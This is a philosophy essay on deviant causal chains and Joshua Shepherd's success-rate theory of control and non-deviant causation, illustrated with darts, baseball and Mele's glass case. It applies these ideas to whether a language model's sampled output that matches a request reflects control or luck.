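# Control and skill as the mark of non-deviant action, applied to AI systems

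## Deviant causation and the appeal to control

A central problem in the philosophy of action is to say what separates the things people do from the things that merely happen to them. Raising an arm is something a person does, while a spasm that jerks the arm up merely happens to them, even though the two movements might look the same. The classic answer is causalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with Donald Davidson. It holds that behaviour is intentional action only if mental states such as intentions cause it in the right way. "In the right way" is needed because an intention can cause exactly what the agent intended by a fluke, so that the agent did nothing intentionally. Philosophers call this deviant or wayward causation, and several of them think that the agent in such cases lacks control. The same question now comes up for AI systems, which sometimes produce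 the result they seemed to be aiming for, but may do so by luck.

Davidson's *Freedom to Act* (1973) describes a man who saws a piano in half because he wants to throw it out of the window and believes that sawing it will help. For a causalist, the want and the belief explain the sawing by causing it. Di Nucci's *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013) notes that many later causalists replace the pair with a single state, an intention or a plan. Shepherd's *The Shape of Agency* (2021) argues that a causalist need only hold that intentional action and its explanation involve some causal condition. Denying even that, Shepherd says, allows intentional actions that neither the agent nor any process involving the agent causes in any way. Critics dispute even this minimal claim, and their examples include habits and automatic movements. But the best-known problem for causalism is that even when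 the right mental state causes the right behaviour, the result may not be an intentional action.

### The glass and the climber

In a 1992 book, Alfred Mele described a philosopher who intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes uncontrollably and knocks the glass over. The case meets the conditions of a simple causal theory, because he intended to knock the glass over and his intention caused it to go over. But as Shepherd says in retelling the case, he did not knock it over intentionally.

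In Davidson's own, older example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that he could do this by loosening his hold. This want and belief unnerve him and cause his hold to loosen, though he never chose to let go.

Giving the climber a proper intention, in addition to his want and belief, does not remove the problem. Davidson anticipated a version of this proposal. If we add a want to loosen his hold, we still have to ask how that want made his hands open. Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* makes the same point about intentions, since we can easily retell the story so that the climber first forms the intention to let go and then loses control of his hands. Mele's philosopher already has an intention from the start. Davidson despaired of "spelling out" how attitudes must cause an action if they are to be the reasons for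 it. He remained a causalist, and still held that the freedom to act is a causal power, but one whose causal conditions nobody could hope to state in full.

Both stories are cases of basic deviance, in which a fluke in the link between a mental state and the behaviour it causes means that the behaviour matches the intention but is not under control. In consequential deviance, the behaviour starts as it should and the fluke comes later, on the way to the result. In Davidson's example, which he took from Daniel Bennett, a gunman's shot goes nowhere near the man he wants to kill, but it panics some wild pigs, and they trample the man to death. Keil observes that the gunman did at least do something intentionally, since he pulled the trigger. The climber did nothing intentionally, so basic deviance challenges the causalist's account of action itself, not just the account of what an action achieves.

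### Why "in the right way" needs filling in

A causalist can exclude the glass case by saying that the philosopher's intention did not cause the movement in the right or normal way. By itself, this only restates the verdict, because people who call the tremor the wrong way already think that the philosopher did not knock the glass over intentionally. An account of action should describe the link between intention and movement so that the verdict follows from the description.

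Physics alone does not supply the description, because a tremor obeys the same laws as a deliberate reach. Keil draws a comparison with the side effects of a medicine. An effect counts as a side effect because nobody wanted it, and no physical property corresponds to that. Calling something "normal" likewise requires a standard.

The philosopher presumably planned to move his hand and did not plan to shake, which makes the agent's plan look like a promising standard. Keil objects that every course of events departs a little from what the agent expected, and most of these departures are harmless. Plans also leave out most of the detail. Someone who means to knock over a glass has no view about which muscles should contract or in what order, so the tremor may not conflict with anything specific in the plan.

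Another proposal is that nothing may come between the intention and the movement. This would rule out the nervousness, but taken literally it would also rule out nearly every other case of action. Schlosser, in *Bending it Like Beckham*, concedes that the chain from a mental state to an action may always include intermediaries, such as the events between brain activity and muscle movement, most of which represent nothing. He thinks a causalist can accept these by distinguishing the level of ordinary psychology, where nervousness belongs, from the level of nerves and muscles. But the causalist then has to explain why some intermediate steps make the causation deviant and others don't.

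Alvin Goldman proposed in 1970 that wants and beliefs cause intentional action in some characteristic way, which neurophysiologists should identify. Keil asks how they would do this. In the climber's case the deliberation works as it should, and nothing in the physiology marks the causal path as deviant. Shepherd has more sympathy for the proposal, because he agrees that judging a case requires modeling the causes at work in it. But he objects that a list of mechanisms does not establish what it is for them to run properly, and that other kinds of agents may act by other mechanisms. The second objection matters more for machines, because a complete physiology of human action would not cover a system without muscles or nerves.

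Torbjörn Tännsjö denies that a general criterion is needed. In his view, each type of action has its own standard, and people have a good enough sense of what it takes to kick a ball or to bend it like the footballer David Beckham. Schlosser replies that Tännsjö never says what the different requirements are. The reply seems right, and it is stronger when the agent is unfamiliar. People get their sense of what kicking takes from having kicked balls and watched others do it, but nobody has comparable experience with a machine that writes.

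### Deviance as loss of control

Schlosser describes a structure that the hardest cases share. A mental state R gives the agent a reason for an action of some type. R causes an intermediate state N, and N causes a movement M. M would have counted as an action of that type if N had not caused it. In Mele's case, R is the intention to knock over the glass, N is the agitation, and M is the sweep of the hand. The problem with N is typically that it appears to undermine the agent's control over M.

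Shepherd's *The Contours of Control* quotes Jesús Aguilar as holding that all cases of deviance involve a loss of control by the agent, and that any plausible solution must therefore restore that control somehow. Shepherd agrees, and so does Di Nucci, a critic of causalism. Di Nucci thinks the climber case persuades people because the climber loses his grip, and the pigs case because nobody can steer a herd of wild pigs. A small change to the glass story supports them. If the philosopher calmly guides his hand along the same path and strikes the glass at the same point, his intention and movement are the same as before, but there is no longer any doubt that he acted intentionally.

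The diagnosis does not amount to a theory until someone says what control is, and doing so risks circularity. Shepherd shows this with a first definition of his own, which he later repairs. Roughly, an agent exercises control, in the service of an intention, to the degree that the agent's *non-deviantly caused* behaviour matches what the intention represents. Without the italicised words, the definition would imply that the philosopher with the shaking hand exercised control perfectly, since the glass went over just as he meant it to. But including them makes the account circular. The case is deviant because the philosopher lacked control, and he lacked control because the match came about deviantly. The account therefore cannot help a reader who is unsure whether the case is deviant.

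Di Nucci warns of a related circularity. If action is behaviour that agents control, and controlling is itself something agents do, then the account explains action in terms of action. He therefore prefers a passive notion of control, on which an agent can be in control of something without actively controlling it.

To escape the first circle, a causalist must be able to establish whether an agent has control without first deciding whether the disputed occasion was deviant. In outline, Shepherd does this by starting with the control an agent possesses, which shows in repeated success, before turning to the single occasion.

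Di Nucci takes the repeated failure to solve the problem of deviant causation as a reason to give up causalism and base an account of action on control instead, without requiring that particular mental states cause the behaviour. Timothy Williamson, whom Shepherd quotes, wrote in 2017 that the causal theory had failed because of deviant causal chains and that none of the later additions to it had worked.

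### How a language model produces text

A language model is a large neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers that developers tune on vast amounts of text. Its basic operation is to compute, for every *token* in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next in a given text. Tokens are short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. The *prompt* is the text that a user or developer supplies. The *context* is everything the network can use at a given step, which includes the prompt, any earlier conversation and whatever the model has already written in its current reply.

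To produce a reply, the software runs the network on the context, picks one token according to the probabilities, adds that token to the context and runs the network again. It repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply or reaches a length limit. Models that "reason" before they answer work the same way, except that they first generate working, which becomes part of the context for the answer.

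Picking a token at random in proportion to its probability is called *sampling*. A setting called *temperature* adjusts how adventurous the sampling is. The network first gives each token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities by the formula

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where z(i) is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that the context is "The glass fell off the", that only three continuations are possible, and that "table" scores 2, "shelf" 1 and "roof" 0. The probabilities then come out as follows.

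| Temperature | "table" | "shelf" | "roof" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

A low temperature favours the most probable token, and a high temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be chosen. At a temperature of zero, the software by convention always chooses the most probable token instead of sampling.

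A computer generates the draws from a starting number, the *seed*, so they are not truly random. The seed fixes the random choices made when the model samples its output. Running the same model with the same context, settings and seed should produce the same reply, apart from small rounding differences that can occur on busy hardware. If only the seed changes, the reply may diverge at the first token where the draw comes out differently, and every later token then follows from a different context.

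Suppose a user asks a model for a sentence of exactly twelve words, and the model returns one. The user would see the same sentence whether the model succeeds on almost any random seed or succeeds on only one in fifty and the user happened to get that one.

Mele's philosopher raises a slightly different worry from luck in the draw. For a closer parallel, suppose a user asks a model for a speech in which the speaker loses his thread. The request is so long and tangled that the model's writing breaks down into half-finished clauses and repetitions, which read exactly like such a speaker. The request caused the result, and the result fits the request, but the fit came from a breakdown, much as the glass fell because of a tremor. The draw need not have been unusual.

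Describing either case as action assumes that something inside the model functions as an intention. Whether anything does is a separate question. If we suppose for now that something does, what would show that the model controlled an output that matched the intention?

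## Having control: success-rates across circumstances

The obvious way to test whether a person's or a machine's success was luck is to see whether it happens again. In Chapter 2 of *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd turns this test into a theory that agents have control to the extent that they can carry out a plan repeatedly and keep doing so when conditions change.

To measure this, we need something for the behaviour to match. Engineers and biologists say that a system, such as a thermostat, has control if they can model its behaviour in terms of goal-states and processes that drive it towards them. Shepherd doesn't object to this usage, but he wants to know what it is for an agent to be in control, as distinct from a device or a part of the agent's own body. His answer starts from a class of mental states he calls plan-states.

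### Plan-states

A plan-state represents something as to be done, and so sets a goal. It also helps cause the agent to do that thing, or at least to attempt it. It is a state of the agent, not of a sub-system inside the agent. Intentions are plan-states. Shepherd leaves open whether desires, urges and some emotions are too, and whether several states can together make up one plan-state, as they would if an intention were just a desire plus a certain kind of belief.

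He adds that the causation must not be accidental. The state has to move the agent towards the goal at least partly because its content sets out a way to get there. If fear of missing a train makes someone run blindly, and they happen to run towards the station, the fear would not meet this requirement.

This may bring back the problem that the theory is supposed to solve. In *The Contours of Control*, Shepherd required that the state be able to play a "non-deviant" causal role. His later book drops the word, but "not accidental" means nearly the same thing. The best defence is probably that the requirement concerns what such a state generally does, and leaves particular occasions open. Intentions to knock things over ordinarily guide the hand, and this remains true when the hand of Mele's philosopher shakes. On that reading, his intention is a plan-state, and whether it caused the movement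 deviantly is still an open question.

The demand that the state belong to the agent is looser. On Shepherd's account, beliefs, fears and intentions belong to the agent, but states of the early visual system do not. Visual processing may well be controlled, but not by the agent. He admits that he relies on intuition to draw this distinction, and expects a detailed psychology of each kind of agent to supply sharper criteria. In Frost, Paul and Shepherd (2021), *APA Author meets critics for Joshua Shepherd, The Shape of Agency*, Sarah Paul objects that he builds his account of intentional action while saying almost nothing about what makes a state the agent's own. Intuition works well enough when the agent is a person, but it helps much less with a system whose parts nobody is used to sorting in this way.

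To describe the content of plan-states, Shepherd borrows from the philosopher Myles Brand, who argued in 1986 that the content of an intention is a plan. Brand modelled a plan as an ordered triple:

Φ = ⟨A, h, g⟩

Here A is a set of types of action, h is a function that orders them by how they depend on one another, and g specifies which results are the goals. Shepherd would let A contain types of behaviour more generally, since he has not yet said what an action is. In a plan for shaving, A includes applying the cream and passing the razor over the skin, and h puts the cream first. In a more complicated plan, h can contain branches, back-up steps and next-best outcomes.

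Brand included g because two people can take the same steps in the same order and still have different plans. In his example, two bakers follow the same recipe, one to get a cake and the other to test the recipe. If the cake comes out badly, the first baker has failed, but the second may have found out what he wanted to know.

Shepherd allows that plan-states might take the form of maps, mental images or other formats besides sentences, and he treats which formats people use as an empirical question. But he doubts that a simple picture of a scene is enough, because a plan needs to include some way of getting to the goal. A picture could show the goal, but it is poorly suited to representing a sequence of steps.

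Carlotta Pavese, in *The Shape of Agency by Joshua Shepherd*, a review for the journal *Mind*, warns that the appeal to plans may lead to an infinite regress. Planning seems to be an action, so if action requires control and control requires planning, then planning requires more planning, and so on. She thinks that denying that planning is an action would be a poor way out, but Shepherd may not need to deny it. The regress starts only if every plan-state comes from an act of planning, and his requirements don't imply that. In a note to the earlier paper, Shepherd suggests treating control over which plan to adopt as control in the service of an intention to decide what to do. That intention can arise without being planned, when a person is unsure.

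### Matching a plan

An agent aims to make its behaviour match its plan, and content approximation is how closely that behaviour matches what the plan-state represents. Shepherd describes a basketball player, Becky, who intends to make a shot that touches neither the rim nor the backboard. The ball hits the front of the rim, then the backboard, and drops in. This is very close to what she intended, but not a perfect match. The match would have been worse if the shot had been an inch shorter and bounced out, and worse still if the ball had missed the rim and backboard entirely.

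A plan contains steps, an order and goals, so behaviour can match one part of a plan and miss another. Someone might perform every step perfectly but in the wrong order, and still get the intended result through luck. Someone else might follow the plan exactly and fail because the plan was bad. Shepherd's young son planned to snatch a piece of cherry candy from his father's hand, but the piece was cola-flavoured, so he couldn't have got what he wanted however dexterous he was. When we say how much control an agent has, we therefore have to specify whether we mean control over a particular step, the goal or the whole plan. The agent has no control over events that the plan does not represent as furthering it.

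### Frankie's home run

For an agent to have a plan-state, Shepherd requires only that it be able, in some circumstances, to cause some part of what is planned. He calls this power *causal potency*. He thinks it would be too strict to require the capacity for perfect execution, since some agents may always aim too high. Causal potency comes in degrees. An agent has *approximation-level potency* to degree D, for a plan-state in given circumstances, if the plan-state can help to cause behaviour there that matches its content to degree D. *Perfect-level potency* is the power to produce a perfect match.

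Potency is much less than control, as Shepherd shows with a baseball player called Frankie. Frankie usually strikes out and has never hit a home run. When he practices with the ball on a tee, he hits the tee more often than the ball. But he has just seen a film and is now convinced that he only needs to believe in himself. He steps up trembling, shuts his eyes, and intends to swing hard and hit a home run. The bat connects, and the ball lands just beyond the fence.

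Potency concerns what a plan-state can bring about in the circumstances at hand, so even a fluke can show a high degree of it. Frankie's intention helped to produce a home run, so he had perfect-level potency in exactly those circumstances. Yet he did not control the home run, even if he had some control over the swing.

To find out how much control Frankie had, we keep his intention the same, change other things slightly, and ask how often he would still have hit a home run. The pitch might come in one mile an hour faster or slower, or an inch higher or lower. His muscles might be a little more tired, or the arc of his swing a little different. From what we know about Frankie, he would hardly ever have hit a home run under these changed conditions.

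### The two definitions

Shepherd states the idea as a definition, which he labels PC, for the possession of control.

**PC.** Take an agent J, a plan-state P, a level of content approximation L and a set of circumstances C. At level L and across C, J has control with respect to P to degree DR if and only if:

- J's rate of success at reaching L across C is DR;
- C is well selected; and
- in every member of C, P is among the causes of J's behaviour.

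L is the minimum closeness of match that counts as a success. C is the set of circumstances in which we count successes. DR, the degree of repeatability, is a number between 0 and 1. If C is finite and we give all its members equal weight, DR is the fraction of them in which J reaches L.

Shepherd's example is Bill, who throws darts in 100 circumstances, each time intending to hit the bullseye.

| Level of content approximation (L) | Successes out of 100 | Degree of control (DR) |
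| --- | --- | --- |
| Hits the bullseye | 11 | 0.11 |
| Lands within one inch of it | 46 | 0.46 |
| Lands within five inches of it | 82 | 0.82 |

The 46 throws include the 11 bullseyes, so another 35 darts came within an inch but missed. Loosening the standard never lowers the success rate. Each of the three figures is Bill's degree of control at a different level, so no single one is his real degree of control. Together they show that he rarely hits the bullseye but usually gets near it, while a count of bullseyes alone would leave out the near misses. We could also score his stance, his release or the direction of his attention, if his plan includes them.

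PC requires that the plan-state be among the causes of the behaviour, but not that it cause the behaviour in the right way. Suppose that on one throw Bill's intention made him so nervous that his arm twitched, and the twitch sent the dart into the bullseye. That throw still counts as one of the eleven. Shepherd can include it because flukes of this kind seldom recur, so they add little to the rate. He thereby avoids the circularity that spoiled his first definition of control, since we can count successes without first deciding which of them were deviant. But PC also gives high scores for outcomes that were likely anyway, and Pavese objects that someone who buys a lottery ticket planning to lose would count as controlling the loss.

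In *The Contours of Control*, Shepherd gave a slightly different version, counting only circumstances in which the agent has the intention and *attempts* to execute it. Attempting seems to be an action, so a definition that mentions it risks explaining action in terms of action, which was Di Nucci's worry about control. Replacing the attempt with a causal role for the plan-state reduces that risk.

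The earlier version also states explicitly that the circumstances are counterfactual, meaning that the agent could have met them, whether or not she ever did. Someone who has thrown only one dart in her life may therefore have a great deal of control over where it goes. A long record of throws is good evidence of control, but control consists in how well she would do across the possible circumstances.

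Pavese objects that PC lists "C is well selected" among the conditions for having control. If a theorist chose the circumstances badly, it would follow that the agent has no control and, since agency requires the capacity for control, is not an agent. She proposes moving the phrase so that PC defines control only *with respect to* a well-selected set. Her claim about agency seems too strong, because PC already defines control relative to C, and an agent who lacked control in one badly chosen set could still have it in another. But she is right that a bad choice of circumstances should leave control unmeasured rather than show that the agent has none. Her version also fits the rest of the chapter better, as she points out.

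PC works badly for comparing agents whose plans differ. Torrey plays darts for fun and Bill is a professional, and both want to hit the triple-twenty, a small target that scores sixty points. Bill has practised for years, so he probably has more plans for hitting it, with more detail about grip, stance and attention. If we scored each man by how well he matched his own plan, we would be measuring them against different standards. Shepherd therefore gives a second definition, for control over a goal.

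**GC.** Take an agent J, a goal G and a set of circumstances C. Across C, J has control over G to degree GC if and only if:

- J achieves G across C at a rate of GC;
- C is well selected; and
- in every member of C, a plan-state that embeds G is among the causes of J's behaviour.

Bill and Torrey can now use any plans that include the triple-twenty as a goal. Bill's better plans raise his score, as they should, because knowing good ways to reach a goal is part of having control over it. The two definitions can also give different results for a single agent. A cook who follows a bad recipe perfectly every time has a lot of control over the steps but very little over whether the cake is any good.

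### Choosing the circumstances

The success-rate depends on which cases are in C. Suppose C contains only the case in which Frankie hits his home run and one in which he misses the ball. His success-rate would be 0.5, better than that of any hitter in history. For Shepherd, a set is large enough when adding more cases makes no real difference to the success-rate. Bill's 100 throws are a fair start, but if they are a random sample of what he would do, another hundred could easily include eight bullseyes or fourteen.

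A large set of circumstances is not enough, since they could all be alike. Shepherd generally advises choosing circumstances roughly as one would build an accurate causal model of the agent and its surroundings. We should say which factors we hold fixed, which we let vary, and sometimes how far. We may also assign probabilities to the circumstances, so that common ones count for more than rare ones. The right choice of circumstances depends partly on the agent and the plan, and partly on what we want to find out, so some may object that it is arbitrary.

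In *The Contours of Control*, Shepherd imagines Nic, a basketball player who makes 91% of his free throws. With no time left and his team one point behind, Nic has to make a free throw to avoid defeat. His teammates are even more nervous than he is, because he has missed his last three, and he missed two that would have won a game the week before. He misses again because he lacks the ability to calm down and take his normal shot. It would be odd to say that his desire to score was too weak.

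Shepherd uses the case to distinguish *hot* control, which we measure across circumstances where other motives such as fear tend to interfere, from *cold* control, which we measure where such motives are absent. Nic's 91% is weak evidence of his hot control if he took most of those shots when little was at stake. Shepherd also distinguishes *narrow* control, where only the agent's own condition varies and everything else stays constant, from *wide* control, where the surroundings vary too. An amateur darts player may throw well only in his own pub with his own darts, while a professional throws well almost anywhere. The two distinctions are independent, so we could measure control that is both hot and narrow by keeping the room and the darts the same and making the player afraid.

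In Chapter 2 of the book, Shepherd doesn't use these labels and lets the theorist fix or vary any factor that matters. But he keeps the idea behind wide control, which is that if two agents succeed equally often, the one who does so across a wider range of conditions is better in at least one sense. An agent who succeeds only in rare conditions still has control in those conditions, and some people train specifically to succeed in such conditions.

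### Why one number is not enough

Suppose an agent is anxious and tired, and faces obstacles she cannot fully predict. We could build one set of circumstances around her anxiety, another around her fatigue and a third around the obstacles. Shepherd imagines success-rates of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.26 for these sets, which he admits are too precise. How much control does she have?

One answer is to pool all the well-selected sets and call the overall rate her basic level of control. If the three sets are the same size and do not overlap, this rate is about 0.59. But if the third set has three times as many members as each of the others, the rate drops to about 0.46, although nothing about the agent has changed. An agent who succeeded 59% of the time in every set would also get the 0.59 she gets when the sets are the same size, so the average alone does not show that she has trouble with obstacles.

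Shepherd rejects pooling for roughly this last reason. We select circumstances to learn how an agent is built and what affects its performance, and mixing the sets often loses that information. He makes an exception for cases where factors interact, as when fatigue does little harm except to someone who is also anxious, because there it helps to look at the combination. But he generally prefers to keep the rates separate and to think of control as something like a histogram, a chart of how often each result occurs, with a dimension for each factor that matters.

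We therefore can't always say which of two agents has more control. If Bill does better than Torrey in every set of circumstances we try, we can uncontroversially say that Bill has more. But if Torrey does better when both are tired and Bill does better when both are nervous, there may be no answer until we specify which conditions we care about. Shepherd regards ordinary remarks about who has more control as loose, sometimes useful and sometimes confused.

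### What explains the rates

A set of success-rates describes what an agent does or would do, and presumably something about the agent explains it. Kim Frost makes this point in the exchange with Frost and colleagues, observing that the word "because" appears nowhere in PC. Frost takes PC to describe a measure that we read off a causal model of the agent, and thinks that what produces the results is a further question.

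Shepherd says that control is, in each case, whatever set of causal properties is sufficient to produce the profile of success. These properties can belong entirely to the agent even though we have to mention circumstances to describe them. Here he follows Rae Langton, who points out that a causal power can be intrinsic, meaning that a thing could have it while existing alone, even if we can't describe it without mentioning other things. For example, a dart player alone on an empty planet might still be very good at darts.

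He thinks the best candidates for these properties are dispositions, such as the fragility of a vase. On a simple theory, a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way when given the stimulus. Philosophers have found many counterexamples to this theory, and it does not obviously allow for a disposition that sometimes fails to show itself. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed in 2008 that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a *suitable proportion* of the relevant cases, which is close to a success-rate.

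Manley and Wasserman saw a problem with comparing dispositions by proportions alone. Suppose humans are too weak to break one object that a giant could break easily, while another object breaks under very light pressure but never under the heavy pressure that giants apply. The two might break in the same proportion of all possible cases, yet we would call the second fragile and giants would call the first fragile. Manley and Wasserman respond by weighting cases differently depending on who is speaking. Shepherd prefers to relate the disposition to a stated set of circumstances from the start. The first object is more disposed to break in giants' hands and the second in ours, and there may be no further fact about which is more fragile.

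He does not want his theory of control to depend on any one theory of dispositions. Barbara Vetter, for example, denies that a disposition needs a characteristic stimulus. But she measures a disposition's strength by the proportion and variety of cases in which it shows itself, so she also needs a way of choosing cases.

Saying that Bill is disposed to hit the bullseye 11% of the time does little to explain why he hits it 11% of the time. Shepherd concedes this for a single set of circumstances, but replies that we learn more by comparing several. If Nic shoots badly in close games, in front of hostile crowds and when scouts are watching, but well in an empty gym, a disposition to tense up under pressure would explain all of these results and let us predict how he will do in a situation we have not tried. Frost finds this explanatory only in a thin sense, though he does not count that as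 a serious fault in a theory meant to guide the building of causal models. That seems about right, since comparing profiles can narrow down what is responsible for an agent's successes, but finding the mechanism requires looking inside the agent.

### Control before ability

Shepherd wants to use control to explain what action is, so he thinks it would be a mistake to explain control as a kind of ability, though that might seem more natural. Philosophers usually understand abilities as powers to *act*, which would make the explanation circular. John Maier, whose account Shepherd discusses, uses action to separate abilities from other powers. On this account, the power to speak Catalan is an ability because speaking is an action, but the power to understand it is not an ability.

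He suggests explaining ability by control instead. On Kadri Vihvelin's well-known analysis, people have an ability to do something if, roughly, they would do it if they tried. This is too demanding, since good golfers sometimes miss easy putts that they are able to sink. If abilities come in degrees, as control does, a golfer can miss occasionally and still have the ability, provided her success-rate across a well-selected set of circumstances is high enough.

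Maier holds that people have an ability when the action is *generally an option* for them. This is meant to explain why a beginner who gets a lucky hole-in-one lacks the ability to do it, and why a skilled golfer who misses a putt still has the ability to make it. Maier treats an option as something we cannot analyse further. Shepherd proposes that an action is an option for an agent in some circumstance just when the agent has enough control over a plan containing the action, across a well-selected set of circumstances that includes that one. He offers this only as an illustration and does not defend a full theory of ability.

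### Probability without an account of deviance

In *Control*, an undated one-page summary of his approach, Stephen Kearns also measures control by how likely success is. He proposes that an agent controls a state of affairs to degree N if and only if the agent's pro-attitudes (wants, intentions and the like) non-deviantly cause it and make it probable to degree N. In his example, a tightrope walker's intention to cross the rope causes his crossing and makes it probable.

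Kearns distinguishes three ways an agent can have more or less control over an object, and Shepherd's framework can accommodate all of them. The tightrope walker is *effective* because he reliably produces the result, which in Shepherd's terms is a high success-rate. His control is *fine* because he can make very small movements, which is success at a strict level of content approximation. It is *extensive* because he controls many things about his body and the rope, which is a matter of how many goals he can reliably achieve.

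Kearns uses "non-deviantly" in his definition, and his first open problem is what non-deviant causation is, so the definition is circular in the same way as Shepherd's first attempt. PC, by contrast, does not refer to deviance. Kearns also leaves open what it means for agents to make things probable. Probability has to be relative to something, since Frankie's home run was quite likely given the exact pitch and swing, but very unlikely given only that Frankie was batting. Shepherd deals with this by requiring a stated set of circumstances.

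But Kearns describes control over something that the agent's attitudes actually brought about, whereas PC concerns only what the agent is capable of. Bill's success-rate is 0.11 whichever of his eleven bullseyes we look at, including the one that came from a twitch. To count only that throw as deviant, Shepherd has to add something about how the intention led to the throw.

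## Non-deviant causation: Shepherd's three conditions

In Chapter 3 of *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd proposes to identify flukes such as Bill's twitch by comparing how the result came about on one occasion with the ways the agent reliably succeeds.

Shepherd calls the route from a plan-state to behaviour a causal pathway. When Bill throws well, the pathway runs through his aim, the swing of his arm and the release of the dart, whereas when he twitches, it runs through his nervousness. A pathway can be a single mechanism, a loose package of mechanisms or a chain of variables in a causal model, since Shepherd expects different kinds of agents to act by very different routes.

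To find out whether a pathway is reliable, we need other cases in which the agent takes it. We can choose these cases to suit what we want to learn when we are measuring an agent's general level of control, but we have much less freedom when we are judging something that actually happened.

### Tormund and the comprehensive set

Shepherd describes a man called Tormund who is both anxious and well rested. If we hold his anxiety fixed and vary other things, he does poorly because his attention scatters. If we hold his rest fixed instead, he does well because his attention is more focused. Both sets of circumstances are well selected. Suppose Tormund succeeds in a way that is unusual for him when anxious but fairly normal when rested. His success looks deviant when judged against the anxious cases but ordinary against the rested ones.

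Neither verdict is right, because each set ignores something about Tormund that affects how well he does. Suppose he succeeds in 70 of 100 cases where he is anxious and rested, 10 of 100 where he is anxious and tired, and 90 of 100 where he is calm and rested. The set that fixes only his anxiety gives a success rate of 80 in 200, or 40%. The set that fixes only his rest gives 160 in 200, or 80%. But Tormund was both anxious and rested, and in that condition he succeeds 70% of the time. We can't work out that figure from the other two rates, because 60, 20 and 100 successes in the three conditions would also give 40% and 80%.

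Shepherd's solution is to start from the actual occasion, whose circumstances he calls "baptismal". We first record the agent's state at that moment, including how anxious and rested the agent is and anything else that affects performance. We then decide what type of situation the agent was in and how situations of that type vary, preferably with a probability for each variation. This gives us a comprehensive set of circumstances, which need not be infinite. Sometimes only a few factors matter. For one of Bill's throws, we might fix his training, mood and tiredness, and let draughts and stray thoughts vary.

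The verdict depends heavily on how much we hold fixed. If we fixed everything about Frankie's home run, including the exact pitch and the arc of the bat, he would presumably hit a home run every time, and his fluke would look like mastery. If we fixed too little, we would again have to choose between Tormund's two verdicts. Shepherd offers no formula for deciding how much to fix. He says that anyone who models a complex system has to make the same judgments about which variables matter and which cases are similar, that the models will often be rough, and that in many cases the facts will be hard to establish.

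This is a fair answer to someone who wants a recipe, but two careful people could still build different comprehensive sets around the same occasion and disagree about whether it was deviant. Shepherd's definition allows for this because it makes non-deviance relative to a set. The actual occasion still rules out sets that misdescribe it, which is enough to settle Tormund's case.

### The definition

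**Non-deviant causation.** Take an agent J, a plan-state P, a comprehensive set of circumstances C and an actual circumstance T that belongs to C. Relative to C, the causation of J's behaviour in service of P is non-deviant in T if and only if:

- *Range:* the behaviour reaches a level of content approximation L, to all or part of P, that is within a sufficiently normal range for J across C;
- *Pathway:* the behaviour comes about by causal pathways that, when J takes them, lead often enough to J's reaching L across C; and
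- *Cause:* P is among the causal influences on the behaviour.

The pathway condition concerns a conditional frequency. If W is the pathway that J actually took, we need to know

Pr(J reaches L | J takes W)

across C. Shepherd does not say how high this has to be, or how common a result has to be to count as normal. These thresholds may differ from one activity to another.

Bill's twitch satisfies the cause condition, since his intention made him nervous. It also does as well on the range condition as his other bullseyes, because all eleven reach the same level. To exclude it, we have to ask how often his twitches send the dart into the bullseye. His hundred throws can't show this, because they include only one twitch, which succeeded, giving twitches a success-rate of 100%. We would have to consider many more cases, perhaps a hundred twitches of which one hits the bullseye. A set of circumstances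 can therefore be large enough to give a stable overall success-rate but too small to show how reliable a rare pathway is.

The range condition excludes a different kind of luck. Suppose a beginner at tennis swings correctly on one serve in fifty, purely by chance, and her serve nearly always goes in when she does. On those occasions she takes a reliable pathway, but she is lucky to have taken it. Shepherd requires that an agent be able to reach the same level repeatedly in circumstances like the actual ones, and the beginner can't.

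The cause condition excludes coincidence. If someone intends to raise his arm and an unrelated spasm raises it first, the movement matches his plan, but the plan did not cause it.

As Shepherd points out in *The Contours of Control*, an agent can still act intentionally on her first attempt, because the other circumstances are counterfactual. The definition does not cover flukes in how she came to have the intention, which Shepherd, following Mele, calls *tertiary* deviance and sets aside.

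He can now repair his first definition of exercising control, which was circular because it contained the phrase "non-deviantly caused".

**EC.** Take an agent J, a plan-state P and an actual circumstance T that belongs to a comprehensive set C. In T, J exercises control in service of P, or of part of it, to degree D if and only if:

- J's behaviour in T matches the content of P, or of that part, to degree D;
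- the behaviour is within a sufficiently normal range for J across C;
- the behaviour comes about by causal pathways that, when J takes them, lead often enough to J's reaching D across C; and
- P is among the causal influences on the behaviour.

The degree D in EC describes how well a single throw matches Bill's plan, so it differs from the success-rate DR in PC. A bullseye that Bill throws well could have a very high D even though he seldom hits one.

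The conditions of EC don't mention "control" or "deviant", so they avoid the original circularity. But the theorist still has to decide what counts as normal, how often is often enough, and which movements belong to the same pathway. The account would become circular again if the theorist made these decisions by consulting intuitions about which cases are deviant.

### The glass, the climber and Frankie

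Mele's philosopher fails the pathway condition. Once his hand is shaking from agitation, it might go anywhere, and it would usually miss the glass. Whether he also fails the range condition depends on how such intentions tend to affect him. If he would usually have kept his nerve and reached for the glass, knocking it over is well within his normal range. If the intention would nearly always have made him shake, he would seldom have knocked the glass over, so he fails the condition. In both cases the intention helped to cause the movement, so he meets the cause condition.

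The same philosopher passes if he calmly guides his hand along the same path, because he would also have succeeded if the glass had been an inch to the left.

This verdict depends on how we describe the pathway. "His intention made his hand move" covers ordinary reaches as well as tremors, so the pathway it describes is fairly reliable. "His intention produced exactly this tremor, with the glass exactly there" describes a pathway that would succeed every time. Shepherd needs a description in between, such as "his intention upset him and his hand shook". We can justify this choice independently of the verdict. Agitation changes how a hand moves, so a causal model that left it out would make poor predictions, and a model that specified the exact tremor would apply to almost nothing else.

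In Davidson's original story, the climber has only a want and a belief. Shepherd leaves open whether these can together make up a plan-state. If they can't, the climber fails the cause condition. If we retell the story so that he first forms an intention to let go, he meets that condition. Whether he also meets the pathway condition depends on how often nerves would have loosened his grip. If fright would usually have made him clutch the rope, he fails it, as the philosopher does.

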